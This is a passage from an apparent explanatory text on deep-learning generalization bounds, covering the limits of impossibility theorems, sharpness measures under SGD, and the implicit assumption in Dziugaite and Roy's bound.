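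These theorems don't rule out a bound that is tight for a particular algorithm and kind of data, or a measure that ranks networks well without estimating their error. Gastpar and colleagues note that sharpness measures might work for SGD from a random initialisation even though they can't work for all algorithms. They recommend stating, with every proposed bound, which algorithms or data it is meant for. For the bound by Dziugaite and Roy, they suggest the unstated assumption might be that SGD usually finds a flat solution not too far from its initialisation. Whether SGD does this depends on the data and the architecture, and the bound doesn't specify when to expect it.
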